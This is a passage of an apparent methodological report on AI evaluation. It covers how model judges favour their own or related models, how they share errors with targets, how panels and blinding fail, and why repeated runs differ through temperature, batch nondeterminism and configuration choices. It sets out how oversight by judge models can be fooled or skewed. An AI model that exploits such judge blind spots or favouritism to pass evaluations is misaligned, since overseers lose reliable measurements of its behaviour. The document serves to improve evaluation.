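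Since the transfer, a different organization maintains the software, so Anthropic's competitors no longer have to trust Anthropic with the design of later versions. The transfer did not affect who runs any particular test. When Anthropic runs Petri on a new Claude model, it still chooses the scenarios, pays for the runs and decides what to publish. In the National Academies' terms, this is internal verification with an outside tool. When UK AISI runs Petri on Claude, the managers and the budget are independent of Anthropic, though Anthropic originally developed the tool. The National Academies accept shared tools where separate ones are impractical, but only if the checkers run additional tests to make sure the tools do not mask errors.

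In an AI evaluation, the judge model is often the shared tool that matters most. If a Petri user picks Claude to judge Claude, the decisive step still depends on the developer's own model, regardless of who maintains Petri.

### When the judge misses errors it would make itself

The statistical sense can be defined with conditional probabilities. Let E be an error by the target, M the event that the judge misses it, and S the event that the judge's own model would have made the same error in the target's place. The judge's overall miss rate is P(M | E), the probability of a miss given an error. Independence requires that

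P(M | E, S) = P(M | E)

In words, the judge is no worse at spotting errors it would make itself than at spotting errors in general.

Suppose a judge misses 10% of all errors but 50% of those its own model would make. Its developers measured the 10% on errors from many different agents, and the judge's model would have made one in ten of those errors. Out of 100 errors, the judge therefore misses 5 of the 10 its model would make and 5 of the other 90. Now it grades two equally bad refund agents. Agent A's errors resemble the mix the developers used, while Agent B runs on the judge's own model and makes most of the same errors.

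| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the judge's model would also make | 10 | 60 |
| Missed among those | 5 | 30 |
| Missed among the rest | 5 | 2 |
| Errors reported | 90 | 68 |
| Reported error rate | 9.0% | 6.8% |

Agent B appears to make about a quarter fewer errors than Agent A. The judge could produce this result without recognising or favouring its own model. The developers measured the published miss rate of 10% correctly, but the shop could not have spotted the problem from that figure.

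### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to get independent errors through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) traces the method to a 1978 proposal. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million.

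In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions written separately by programmers at two universities. The engineer Jack Ganssle reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that many versions failed on the same inputs. According to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), the individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one version failed at once substantially more often than independence would predict.

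Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the particular problem they had set. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and that the informal arguments for this assumption are too weak to make it an axiom.

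The programmers had worked separately, but on the same problem and from the same specification, and some inputs were evidently hard for many of them. Language models from different companies may have even more in common, since they learn from similar text and sometimes from each other's output. The overlap in their errors has to be measured, but raw agreement is a poor way to do it, because two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 80% of them, however different their mistakes. A better measure is how often both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, so a rate of 5% would show a strong connection between their errors.

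In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) proposed CAPA, a similarity metric for language models, and used it to study model judges. According to the summary in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), they found that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves. On this evidence, a judge can favour the target even when it is not grading its own answers or those of a model from its own family.

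### Measuring a judge's leniency towards its own family

A judge shows self-preference when it is more lenient towards its own output, and same-family preference when it is more lenient towards models from its own developer's model family. Both are easy to mismeasure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best answers. The usual solution is to compare how different judges score the same answer.

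Awuni and colleagues did this with four families of older open-weight models (models that anyone can download): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, only those of its relatives. If P(j, c) is the average support that judge j gave to family c, where a win counts 1 and a tie ½, the same-family preference of family f is

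P(f, f) − (average of P(j, f) over the other three judges)

Qwen's answers received support of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others. Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, so the difference was 0.076 for both families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have given 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers corrects for this difference in quality. By this measure, the judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 6.7 percentage points on average.

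Awuni and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the quality, length and style of the answers. Sharing a family with the judge added 0.299 to the log-odds of the judge's support, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. When they also controlled for the probability that the judge's own model assigned to the words of the answer, the coefficient fell to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. Text from the judge's own family was roughly twice as probable per word as text from other families, so much of the effect is associated with how familiar the text is to the judge. They do not claim that familiarity causes the preference, since some common factor could make an answer both more predictable and more likely to get the judge's support.

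These judges matched the consensus of two human graders on only 57% of the items where the humans agreed. They also changed the winner in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, which is more often than if they had guessed at random. The study counts each reversed pair as a tie, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs. The true preference may therefore be larger than 6.7 points.

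Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two from each of four families, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

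A simple count of wins would also have been misleading here. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also put Opus first overall, and it ranked itself 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competitors, but this was still higher than the other judges ranked them. Scores and ranks could even give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

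Judges also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues do not treat this as separate proof of same-family preference, because the average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Its size still suggests some same-family preference. If judges favoured only their own answers, the average would be about 0.6 places. If the two judges in each family count equally, an average of 1.27 means that judges also ranked their sibling's answer more than one place higher than outsiders did, on average. The study cannot show whose rankings were right, because the physicians' blinded review was still incomplete.

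*K-Bench* is closer to the work of an evaluation agent, because its judges inspected the files that agents had produced. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, ran nine models on 178 scientific requests from real users, and three judges scored every run out of 10. Two of the judges, gpt-5.6-sol and grok-4.5, were also contestants. The researchers calculated each one's self-preference as

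(own score − average score for the others) − (the same difference according to the other judges)

which cancels both the judge's general strictness and the real quality of its work. The result was 0.11 points for grok-4.5 and 0.83 for gpt-5.6-sol. The second figure does not mean that gpt-5.6-sol gave itself unusually high marks. It scored its own runs about 0.2 points below the other judges' average, but scored everyone else's about a full point below. This decided first place.

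| Judge | Score for gpt-5.6-sol | Score for claude-opus-5 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| grok-4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| qwen3.8-max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average of all three | 8.04 | 7.62 |
| Average without gpt-5.6-sol | 8.11 | 8.22 |

The same judge also ranked its sibling, gpt-5.6-luna, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell favouritism from a real disagreement about quality. Without human scores for the runs, they can't rule out that gpt-5.6-sol could have found faults in claude-opus-5's work that the other judges missed.

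### Do precise criteria remove the preference?

A rubric of yes-or-no criteria leaves a judge less discretion than a ranking does. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges using such rubrics still favor their own output. They chose criteria that code can check, such as "no commas" or whether a program passes a particular test, and had twelve models judge by reading whether outputs met them. Code supplied the right answers, so the researchers could count how often a judge marked a failed criterion as passed. They divided each judge's rate of such mistakes on its own output by its rate on the output of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

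On instruction-following, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On programming, most judges' ratios were clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78, and GPT-5's was 20. The ratio of 20 overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly and a ratio between two small error rates can be very large. But the few errors it missed were disproportionately its own, as in the worked example above.

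Code could not verify subjective medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4 to 5 points out of 100 higher than that vote did. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or each other. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, and for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. Self-preference was much more severe when judges compared two answers directly than when they used rubrics.

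### How much of this is just poor judging?

A model that could not solve a maths problem may only be guessing when it has to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one. Earlier studies counted it as self-preference if the model chose its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured

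Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

If the judge is only guessing, Δ should be about zero. A replication of four earlier lines of research applied this test to 37,448 pairs of evaluations. On one set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B had chosen its own wrong answers 28.3% of the time, but its Δ was −2.1 percentage points, so it showed no self-preference. Qwen 2.5 72B had chosen its own 54.1% of the time, and its Δ was still 20 points. Overall, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

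Subtracting 89.6% from the figures in the other studies would be a mistake, because the original measure counts every choice of a wrong answer as bias. A judge that flips a coin therefore scores 50%, and much of what the control removed was guesswork of this kind. The medical study, *K-Bench* and the study of judge panels compare different judges on the same work, so a judge that guesses gains no advantage. However, a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one will support every model that gives it, including itself, and these three studies cannot distinguish that error from favouritism.

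Pombal and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the effect by grouping the programming tasks by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's self-preference ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from about 6 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is too close to 1 to count as self-preference. So difficulty explains part of the effect for some models, but apparently not all of it. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control, because it matches answers to the same question, but most of the models they tested are older.

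A judge can inflate a target's score without favouring it. A judge that cannot solve a task will miss wrong answers to it whichever model wrote them, and a target with the same weaknesses will give more of those wrong answers. Favouritism and shared weaknesses can both inflate the score, but they need different remedies. Replacing the judge with an equally weak model from another company may remove favouritism, but it will not help with tasks that neither judge can solve.

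### Judges from other vendors

The most direct remedy is a rule that no model grades its own family. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) built this rule into a system in which a pool of models writes test questions, answers them and scores the answers. When the system scores a model, it can drop every judge from the same vendor, which keeps same-family preference in the narrow sense out of the score.

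Apartsin and Aperstein also measured how much difference the rule made. They used GPT-4o mini as both judge and candidate in three areas (clinical reasoning, legal analysis and drug interactions) and compared its leniency towards itself with that of judges from other vendors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences were +0.04, −0.04 and −0.04. Dropping same-vendor judges moved no score by more than 0.016 and changed no ranking. These results are reassuring, but they come from only three candidates and 40 questions per area, and some of the candidates' scores were far apart. On drug interactions, the scores were 0.770, 0.682 and 0.497, so a bias of a few hundredths could not have changed the ranking. In *K-Bench*, by contrast, the top two models were only 0.42 points apart on a 10-point scale, and gpt-5.6-sol's self-preference was twice that gap.

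A less obvious drawback of the rule is that different targets face different judges. In the *K-Bench* scores, if the panel drops gpt-5.6-sol as a judge only for OpenAI's models, gpt-5.6-sol's own score rises from 8.04 to 8.11 and claude-opus-5 stays at 7.62. The rule against self-preference would therefore widen gpt-5.6-sol's lead, because the strictest judge on the panel would no longer score it. Dropping that judge for every target puts claude-opus-5 ahead, 8.22 to 8.11. Comparisons are safer when every target has the same judges and those judges come from vendors with no model in the contest. If that is impossible, the evaluator has to correct for each judge's strictness.

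The vendor's name also doesn't reliably show whether two models are related. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or distillation (training one model on another's output). They cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. A supplier might fine-tune the refund agent on conversations generated by another company's model, and the shop couldn't tell this from the agent's label.

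Evaluators can also choose an auditor that is independent of the models under test. In a second experiment, Ansari and colleagues simulated consultations between doctors and patients. The auditor, which played every patient, was a Mistral model, chosen because none of the eight models under test came from that company. Judges still ranked their own models' consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, so using an independent auditor does not ensure that the judge is impartial.

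### Mixed panels

A panel of judges from several families dilutes each judge's self-preference without discarding any judge. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges contributed more to the improvement than the variety of families did. An evaluator who excludes the best available judge for the sake of diversity may therefore have a worse panel.

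A judge panel's membership can decide its result. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from the same model family as a candidate gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. In *K-Bench*, 335 runs received approval from exactly two of three judges, and gpt-5.6-sol rejected 311 of them. In these split decisions, the majority vote mostly reflects what the other two judges had in common.

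*CoEval* proposes identifying bad judges without knowing the right answers, by giving less weight to judges that disagree with the rest. This works well against judges that are wrong at random. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that gave random scores to a panel of four, the weighted panel kept its accuracy, while a simple average lost about a third of its correlation with the truth. But when they added five judges that all made the same systematic error, the five outnumbered the four good judges and received all the weight, and the ranking was reversed. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the judges' errors are independent. Correlated errors also reduce the value of each additional judge.

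### Hidden identities

Hiding the names of the models takes almost no effort but achieves very little. Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their questions with the names visible. The judges' self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so showing the names, if anything, reduced it slightly.

*K-Bench* took further steps to hide the models' identities. It removed model and company names from the text, gave the folders coded names, and withheld the cost per token because that would have identified the vendor. The self-preference of 0.83 points appeared despite these steps. The judge still has to read the answer, and the likelihood measurements by Awuni and colleagues suggest that the wording alone may influence it. Evaluators should still hide names, which might affect a judge in other ways, but they should not cite hidden names as evidence that the judge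 was impartial.

### Code checks

A database query that checks for a refund belongs to no model family, so on any question it can decide, it eliminates both favouritism and the errors that a model judge shares with the target. The code must do the checking itself, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted even when models judged outputs against perfectly objective criteria.

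Tests written in code can still share errors with the system they check if the same model writes both. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the period starts at purchase or delivery. If a model writes both the refund agent's eligibility tool and its test, it may misread the rule the same way both times, and the test will pass despite the mistake. According to Shape of Code, cheap AI-written software has led people to experiment again with many versions of a program, and a tester could likewise have models write several versions of a check. But the versions that Knight and Leveson studied were written by different people, and some still failed on the same inputs. A person who knows what the policy means should settle the ambiguity before a person or model writes the check.

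### Errors that all current models share

None of the remedies that rely on models can reveal an error that every model makes. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from three competing companies, judge 573 answers to science questions. All three gave identical verdicts on every item. Their correlation with the answer key was 0.86, and Apartsin and Aperstein take this as a sign that capable judges converge independently on the truth. But the correlation was not perfect, so the verdicts must sometimes have differed from the key. In those cases, either the key was wrong, which is possible because it accepted only exact matches, or all three models made the same mistakes. A panel of the three would have reported complete agreement either way.

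The same limit applies to studies that use models to decide what is correct. When Pombal and colleagues measured bias on medical criteria against a vote of five models, any error that most of the five shared counted as correct. *K-Bench* found that its judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. Brueckner and colleagues say this shows that the ranking would change little with a different judge, not that the scores are right.

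Finding shared errors requires a source of truth outside the models, such as a database, a human expert or a fault that the tester has planted. The shop can also use such a source to estimate the two miss rates in the worked example. It would collect runs in which a database check or a person has confirmed an error, then run the judge's own model through the same scenarios in the role of the refund agent. Any errors the model repeats are shared with the target. If the judge misses 40% of the shared errors and 8% of the others, the shop knows that it cannot trust the judge with agents built on that model, and which kinds of conversation to send to a person.

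## Repeatability and the sources of run-to-run differences

A judge that is fully independent of the target can still give two different verdicts on the same conversation. For example, a team might send the same trace of a refund agent to the same judge with the same rubric on two days, and the agent might pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Because the conversation is identical, the difference must come from the evaluation.

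### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for such differences. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. Precision has different names depending on those conditions.

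| Term | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, over a short time | Nothing on purpose |
| Intermediate precision | Procedure and place, over a longer time | Possibly calibration, operators or measuring system |
| Reproducibility | The object, or a similar one | Place, operators and measuring system, and possibly the procedure |

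The shop measures repeatability when it runs the same instrument on the same agent twice in one afternoon. It measures intermediate precision when it runs the test every month while model providers update their services. When the agent's supplier builds its own version of the test and compares results, the comparison measures reproducibility. The vocabulary advises stating which conditions were changed and which were kept. This is useful in AI research, where "reproducible" often covers all three terms.

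A repeatable result can still be wrong. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is repeatable, and so is a judge that gives every conversation a passing grade. Metrologists call a constant error systematic and an unpredictable one random, and only random errors show up as differences between runs.

### Decisions that depend on repeatability

Suppose the shop releases a new version of its agent only if it turns away an impostor, and the version under test does so 90% of the time. If the developers may rerun a failed test twice, the version's chance of passing rises to 99.9%. If the shop requires five passes in five runs, the chance falls to 59%. The rule about repeats therefore determines which versions the shop blocks, and it should be part of the instrument.

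Detecting a regression, meaning a change that made the agent worse, depends on how much scores vary when nothing has changed. If scenario i passes with probability pᵢ and the runs are independent, the variance of the number of passes is

Var(score) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Under this formula, how often chance alone would produce a fall like the refund agent's, from 90 passes on Monday to 84 on Tuesday, depends on how stable each scenario is. If each of the 100 scenarios passes with probability 0.9, the standard deviation is 3 points, and an unchanged agent will score at least six points lower on the second day about one time in ten. If instead 85 scenarios always pass, 5 always fail and 10 pass with probability 0.5, the average is still 90, but a fall that large would happen by chance only about once in 170 pairs of days. Developers can't tell these two cases apart from the overall score, so they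 need to know how stable each scenario is.

Comparing two versions is harder than comparing one version with a fixed pass mark, because both scores vary and their variances add. Adding a third version widens the gap that chance alone produces between the best and worst scores.

### Flip rate and decision consistency

Flip rate is how often repeated grading of the same item changes the verdict, and decision consistency is the probability that two runs give the same verdict. If an item passes with probability p and the runs are independent, then

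decision consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

chance that two runs disagree = 2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, two runs agree 82% of the time. All k runs agree with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 59% for five runs.

Some researchers define "flip rate" differently, as the share of runs that go against the majority verdict. This is 10% for p = 0.9, so anyone comparing flip rates from two papers has to check how each one defines the term.

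| Chance of a pass | Runs against the majority | Two runs disagree | Five runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 6% |

### Sampling temperature and provider defaults

A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

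P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If a judge's score for "pass" is one unit higher than its score for "fail", and no other token is possible, it passes the item 73% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Test software that leaves the temperature unset runs at the provider's default. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found this problem in aisev, the open-source safety-testing software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without a temperature or a seed (a number that fixes the random choices), so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Verdicts on items near the pass mark changed between identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs, which is close to the maximum possible for a pass-or-fail verdict.

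Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make grading deterministic, though many developers assume it does. Tamba tested this with 690 calls to models from two providers. Verdicts changed less often between runs, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba forced greedy decoding by allowing only the top token at each step. A safety test that depends on one close verdict can therefore pass or fail by luck. Because all seven items were borderline, the result doesn't indicate how often verdicts on ordinary items change.

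*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on two older OpenAI models used as judges. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The table gives the average share of trials that went against the majority.

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

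Yagubyan takes the 13.6% average at temperature 1 to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. By the arithmetic above, the chance that two runs disagree is at least the minority share and can be almost twice that, so the true figure is between 14% and about 24%. The flips were concentrated in a few questions, with medians of only 4% and 6% but eight of the 29 questions above 20% for each judge. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so a test with clearer differences should produce fewer flips.

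The flips that remained at temperature 0 are harder to interpret. Yagubyan attributes them to the provider's computing systems, but the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. If the temperature test did the same, a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first would change its verdict even if its output were deterministic. GPT-4.1-mini flipped half the time on one question at temperature 0, which fits that explanation. The 10-trial series also tend to understate the minority share slightly, so part of the apparent improvement may come from running fewer trials.

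Other studies also found that judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), earlier studies found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of its scores for the same item rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average of the five scores matched the items' true order equally well at every temperature, with a correlation of about 0.88, but the items were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels.

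A low flip rate can also hide unstable reasoning. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four judges check the output of two simulated human-resources applications against yes-or-no criteria. The judges gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. But when a criterion required counting words, the most common count appeared in as few as 19% of a judge's runs. If the limit is 200 words, a judge that counts 150 in one run and 163 in the next will pass the text both times. The same variation would flip the verdict on a 195-word text. Shergadwala recommends checking such criteria with code.

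### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, traces the main cause to the way servers group requests:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1000 + 4 back to 1000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8, which it rounds to 1010.
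2. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The software may give a whole list to one processing core or split it among several, and each choice adds the numbers in a different order.
3. The software makes that choice partly according to the batch size, which is the number of requests that the server processes together.
4. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at a quiet moment and at a busy one.
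5. The differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the other one can come out on top. Every later token then follows from a different text, and a judge may reach a different verdict.

A customer can get different outputs for the same request because the other customers' requests to the server change. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return the same outputs. Engineers often attribute the variation to parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the usual cause. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got the same result each time.

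The company then asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". An answer of this length has many near-ties between possible next tokens, so a judge that writes out long reasoning before its verdict probably has more chances to diverge between runs than one that returns a single word.

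### What deterministic inference costs

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. The rewritten operations are slower, because the best way to divide the work on a full server leaves cores idle on a nearly empty one. With a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

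Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, and mostly between 25% and 45% slower. The post compares this with the 62% slowdown implied by an increase from 26 seconds to 42, but the two tests used requests of different lengths. In 50 trials with prompts of various lengths, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

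Research in 2026 has concentrated on servers that handle both requests that need determinism and requests that don't. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch onto slower operations, which in one measurement cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, replays it in a fixed order to check it, and discards any tokens that could differ between runs. Only requests that need determinism require this extra work.

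*LLM-42* suits a public service better than an evaluation, where every request may need determinism. *CoRun* (2026) found that when all requests need it, *LLM-42* is slower than the original remedy. *CoRun*'s own method, which pads batches to a fixed shape so that the order of additions never changes, was faster than *LLM-42* under the same condition.

When nobody is waiting for the results, an evaluation can usually run a third slower without causing problems. Lack of control over the server is a bigger obstacle. An evaluator who runs an open-weight judge on its own machines can turn on a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch invariance* describes such a mode for another widely used program. An evaluator who calls a commercial model over the internet can't control how the provider's chips add numbers. Even on the evaluator's own machines, a different chip or software version can change the result,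 so both belong in the log.

Determinism also hides how close a verdict was. A borderline trace gets the same verdict every time, although a trivial change to the prompt might reverse it. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Seeds let an evaluator keep the variation and still repeat the test. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the same input and seed always give the same output, even at temperatures above 0. An evaluator can run each scenario with seeds 1 to 20, see how much the results vary, and later recreate any run exactly.

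### Changes from one month to the next

A test repeated monthly is exposed to changes that don't affect two runs in the same afternoon. A provider may retire the judge's model, and switching to a new version can shift scores even if nothing else changes. Services between the tester and the model can change too. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ignored one setting for how much effort recent Claude models should spend on reasoning. It then began passing the setting on. A tester using OpenRouter to run a Claude judge could have sent identical requests in May and July and received more thorough reasoning in one month than in the other.

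Scores can also change if the provider switches to a compressed copy of the model, which stores its numbers with fewer digits. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared compressed and fuller-precision versions of three small open-weight models in 54 paired tests. The median change in score was 1.7 percentage points, but the largest was 20.7, so the average effect of compression would be a poor predictor of the change in any one test.

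The environment can change between runs as well, which is why testers reset it and fix the clock.

### The target's own randomness

The target is a language model too, and its behaviour varies for the same reasons. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and found that whether a model refused could depend on the combination. A tester that sets the target's temperature to 0 would miss this variation if the product runs at a higher temperature. An agent that skips the identity check in one conversation out of ten has a real fault that customers will encounter.

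Variation in the target is therefore part of what the test measures, and variation in the judge is measurement error. An evaluator can separate them by grading each trace several times. If Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | trace)] + Var(E[Y | trace])

The first term is the variation between gradings of the same trace, which only the judge can cause. The second comes from whatever made the traces differ, such as the target, the environment or the auditor's wording.

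Suppose the refund agent skips the check in 10% of runs and each grading has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The total variance in grades is 0.120, of which 0.048 comes from the judge and 0.073 from differences between traces. The judge accounts for about 40% of the variance, so a more consistent judge would help. If the judge's share were 2%, the shop would learn more by paying for additional conversations than by improving the judge.

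### Measuring a noise floor

Researchers can measure random variation by sending identical requests and recording how much the answers differ. The typical difference is called the noise floor. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues did this in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination. They gave four models invented job and loan applications and medical cases, changing only the name to suggest one of six combinations of race and gender. They also repeated each request, usually two or three times, because the client software fixed the temperature and offered no seed for most of the models. They collected 7,909 decisions in all.

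An early draft of the study compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores with the typical difference between two identical runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, and the researchers took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They later realised that six random numbers spread out more than two do, so for normally distributed noise the expected ratio is 2.25 even if names have no effect. The same error affects verdicts. If an item fails with probability 0.1 on each run, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but at least one of six runs differs from the others 47% of the time.

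The correction matters when comparing several agents. Suppose the shop's test has a standard deviation of 3 points. Two runs of the same agent will differ by 3.4 points on average. If the shop tests six identical copies, the best will beat the worst by 7.6 points on average, and a supplier could present that gap as a ranking.

When Morla and colleagues compared the disparity among six groups with a noise floor for six groups, most of the apparent disparity disappeared. A separate test for a consistent order among the groups still found small effects in four sets of hiring decisions, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the standard deviation of the noise. White male names scored lowest in all four. A difference smaller than the noise in a single run can therefore be real and detectable if it recurs across many cases. The noise floor is less useful for a model whose outputs hardly vary between runs. In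 six sets of decisions, an open-weight model had so little noise that dividing by it gave huge, meaningless ratios.

### Configurations that reverse a ranking

*SafetyRepro* measures how much results depend on choices that evaluators make before the first run. Li and colleagues tested the three small models on five published benchmarks for properties such as truthfulness and social bias. They varied the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, using only options from earlier benchmarks or research. All three models shared 48 configurations on each of four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth.

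For each pair of models, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which model A beats model B, N₋ the number in which B beats A, and |C| the total. The study measures how often the ranking goes against the majority by

ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

For a pair of models, ρ is 0 if the same model wins under every configuration and 0.5 if each wins under half of them. On every benchmark, at least one pair changed places when the configuration changed. On XSTest, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. A reversal counts however small the margin, so some of these may be near-ties, but an evaluator who wanted a particular model to rank first on XSTest could still have found a respectable configuration that produced that result.

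The results also differed between software packages. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used packages, including UK AISI's Inspect, with greedy decoding and the same nominal settings. Its scores varied by up to 21.7 percentage points on a truthfulness benchmark and 22.7 on a bias benchmark. Much of this may come from how each package reads an answer. One compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, while another compares those of the letters A to D. In metrology this is called poor reproducibility, and running any one package more often would not fix it. The conference abstract of *SafetyRepro* concludes that a statement such as "model A is safer than model B" describes the model and the test software together. The researchers used one set of questions per benchmark. They also tested small models, and larger ones may prove steadier.

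### Judges without a temperature setting

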